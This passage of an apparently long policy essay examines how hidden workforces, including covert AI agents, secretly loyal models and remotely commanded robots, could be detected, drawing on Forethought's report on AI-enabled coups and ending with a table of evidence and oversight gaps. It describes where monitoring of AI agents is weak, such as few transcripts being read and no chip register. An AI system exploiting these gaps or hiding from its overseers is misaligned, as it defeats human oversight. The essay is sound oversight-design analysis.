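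American employers must check the identity documents of everyone they hire, and many also compare them with government records through an online system called E-Verify. E-Verify catches invented identities but not stolen or borrowed ones, because those match the records of a real person who is allowed to work. North Korea's IT workers use such identities to get hired. Handing over work laptops in person would make this fraud harder, but it would burden honest remote workers.

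Banks look for unusual payments, such as many people's wages going into one account. American financial institutions sent the Treasury about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. If each one took half an hour to read, reading them all would take about 1,300 people working full time for a year. The reports are therefore most useful once investigators have a name to search for. Payment records are very good for tracing the rest of a network from a known member, but less good for finding that member in the first place.

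Almost none of this oversight would detect an AI workforce, because AI workers have no wages, passports or bank accounts. Tax returns would show a company's output growing while its payroll shrank, but they would show the same for any honest company that had replaced staff with AI.

### When the government is the employer

Nearly all the information described so far goes to the executive branch, through its attorneys general, emergency agencies, tax offices and treasuries. A president or prime minister running a hidden workforce could order national agencies not to look for it, or classify what they found.

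The American state laws would do little to stop this. The Illinois law applies only to nongovernmental developers. California and Illinois both exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company could therefore run agents for a federal agency under a contract that forbade it to tell the state.

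A legislature controls public spending and can question officials, but secrecy may prevent its members from using what they learn. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but couldn't say so in public. A special court had been approving the secret collection of Americans' phone records since 2006. The public found out in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme.

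Overseers in the legislature and the courts knew about the phone records programme, but it changed only after the press told people who were free to object. A plan for overseeing a government's AI workforce therefore has to specify what legislators and judges may do with secret information, as well as who receives it.

### The remedies in the coups report

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups first recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI or get around a developer's security. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, that no official command enough of it to stage a coup alone, and that government AI not serve a party or its leader.

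Technical measures would make these rules harder to break. Developers would divide the work of building a model among separate teams, so that nobody controlled every stage, and more than one person would review the code. They would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. If the model later changed, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. Auditors looking for secret loyalties would have access to the training data as well as the model. The report cites an experiment in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

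The report proposes giving many employees, government officials, independent experts and legislators from every major party information about how AI is used, and releasing redacted versions to the public. If a country merged its AI projects into one, legislative committees and courts would oversee the merged project, ideally together with allied countries, and the legislature might have to approve its senior appointments.

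Involving many bodies helps partly because each one adds another chance of detection. Suppose four of them each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a hidden workforce within a year. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If a president controls three of them, it falls to 30%. The bodies also have different powers. A legislature can cut off money, a court can order someone to hand over records, an auditor can interpret them, and a newspaper can publish what it learns without official permission, at least where the law protects the press.

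According to the report, a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but couldn't change some of them alone, such as a supplier's terms of service, and other powerful people would have reason to defend the rest. In the report's view, many leaders would also seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This argument is persuasive for a government that rents its AI from several companies, but much less so for one that has its own copy of a model on its own servers, where a supplier can't see how the government uses it. Even then, cancelling an audit or dismissing an independent supplier would leave evidence that legislators and journalists could investigate.

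### The danger of finding everyone

A system that could find every hidden workforce would also find many groups with good reasons to hide. An underground newspaper, a banned trade union and a network helping refugees all have workers, payments and secret meeting places. The system would give a government a powerful means of repression. The government could also hide its own workforce from it, so the monitoring might make a coup easier.

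Democracies can misuse such powers too. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests that had blocked streets and border crossings. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that using the powers was unreasonable and that freezing the accounts violated the constitution. The ruling came almost two years after the freezes, which had lasted only days, so legal limits may allow an abuse to be punished without preventing it.

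Companies also object to audits because the logs that show what agents are doing contain research plans, unreleased designs and customers' private documents. Each additional auditor is another person a rival could bribe or hack. If four bodies each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%.

One reply is to monitor equipment instead of people. An Astral Codex Ten post compares the AI Futures Project's proposed rules for AI chips with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. Similar rules would, by the post's guess, move the chip industry from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The post adds that banks already check their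 customers' identities, and that American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to do the same for certain sales.

The comparison counters the claim that a chip register would create a police state. It is less reassuring about monitoring agents, because a chip's location doesn't show what the agents on it are doing. Even with medicines, pharmacies enter each patient's purchase in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The AI Futures Project's plan would protect ordinary users' privacy by stopping companies from storing their conversations with chatbots, but this would also destroy evidence about agents run through ordinary accounts.

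A threshold would keep small users out of the system, but it would have to reflect the size of the workforce. The state laws set theirs at 10²⁶ operations used in training, equivalent to about 4,000 H100s running for a year, whereas the size of a workforce depends on how many copies of the model are running. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents running agents, enough for about 8,000 agents on Karnofsky's estimate, would exempt almost every household and small business. An actor could stay below it by splitting the work among shell companies, so regulators would have to add together the computing that one owner controlled.

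Confidential checks can protect much of the remaining confidential information. Illinois lets a company keep documents on its premises and forbid auditors to copy them or take notes. An auditor could then tell the state whether the declared agents accounted for all the computing, without describing the research. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, and a redacted report might leave out details that would have alarmed them.

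Using several independent monitors helps protect against a dishonest auditor but increases the risk of a leak. Each monitor could hold only part of the information, with a tax office seeing wages, a chip regulator seeing equipment and an auditor seeing logs. A court would have to approve combining them, which would slow down honest investigations as well as abusive ones. That delay seems worth accepting for records about people, but it is harder to accept for logs at the largest AI companies, where a project might need only a few months. Evaluators there should therefore have continuous access without a new court order.

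The table matches each kind of hidden workforce with the evidence most likely to expose it and the main gap in December 2026.

| Hidden workforce | Best signature | Who could see it | Present gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that a company hides from the public | Logs and computing bills | Auditors, embedded evaluators, employees | No known duty to disclose the number or purpose of agents, and evaluators' access is voluntary |
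| AI agents hidden from the company's own leaders | Unauthorised computing or odd transcripts | The company's security staff | People read very few transcripts |
| AI agents at a secret site | Missing chips, power use and heat | Chip regulators, power companies, foreign intelligence | No complete register of chips |
| AI agents working for a government | Spending, contracts and officials who talk | Legislators, courts, suppliers, the press | State AI laws largely exclude government work, and secrecy can silence those who know |
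| Secretly loyal AI in other people's service | Training data and code | Auditors with full access | The American state laws require no specific audit for secret loyalties |
| Robots built in secret | Orders for motors and magnets | Suppliers, customs offices, foreign intelligence | Outsiders see little of China's domestic supply |
| Openly sold robots with a hidden commander | Control of software updates | Owners, independent software auditors | Owners may be unable to check who else can give orders |
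| Remote workers with false identities | Many laptops or wages going to one place | Employers, banks, police | Stolen and borrowed identities pass routine checks |
| Forced labourers | Escapees, ransom payments and guarded buildings | Labour inspectors, police, banks, charities | Local authorities may not act |
| Unwitting workers hired by AI agents | One customer's orders and payments | Hiring websites, payment companies | No general requirement to link an agent to a responsible person |
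| People in a secret state programme | Defectors, accidents and purchases | Foreign intelligence, legislators, the press | Exposure can take many years, and the programme may continue afterwards |
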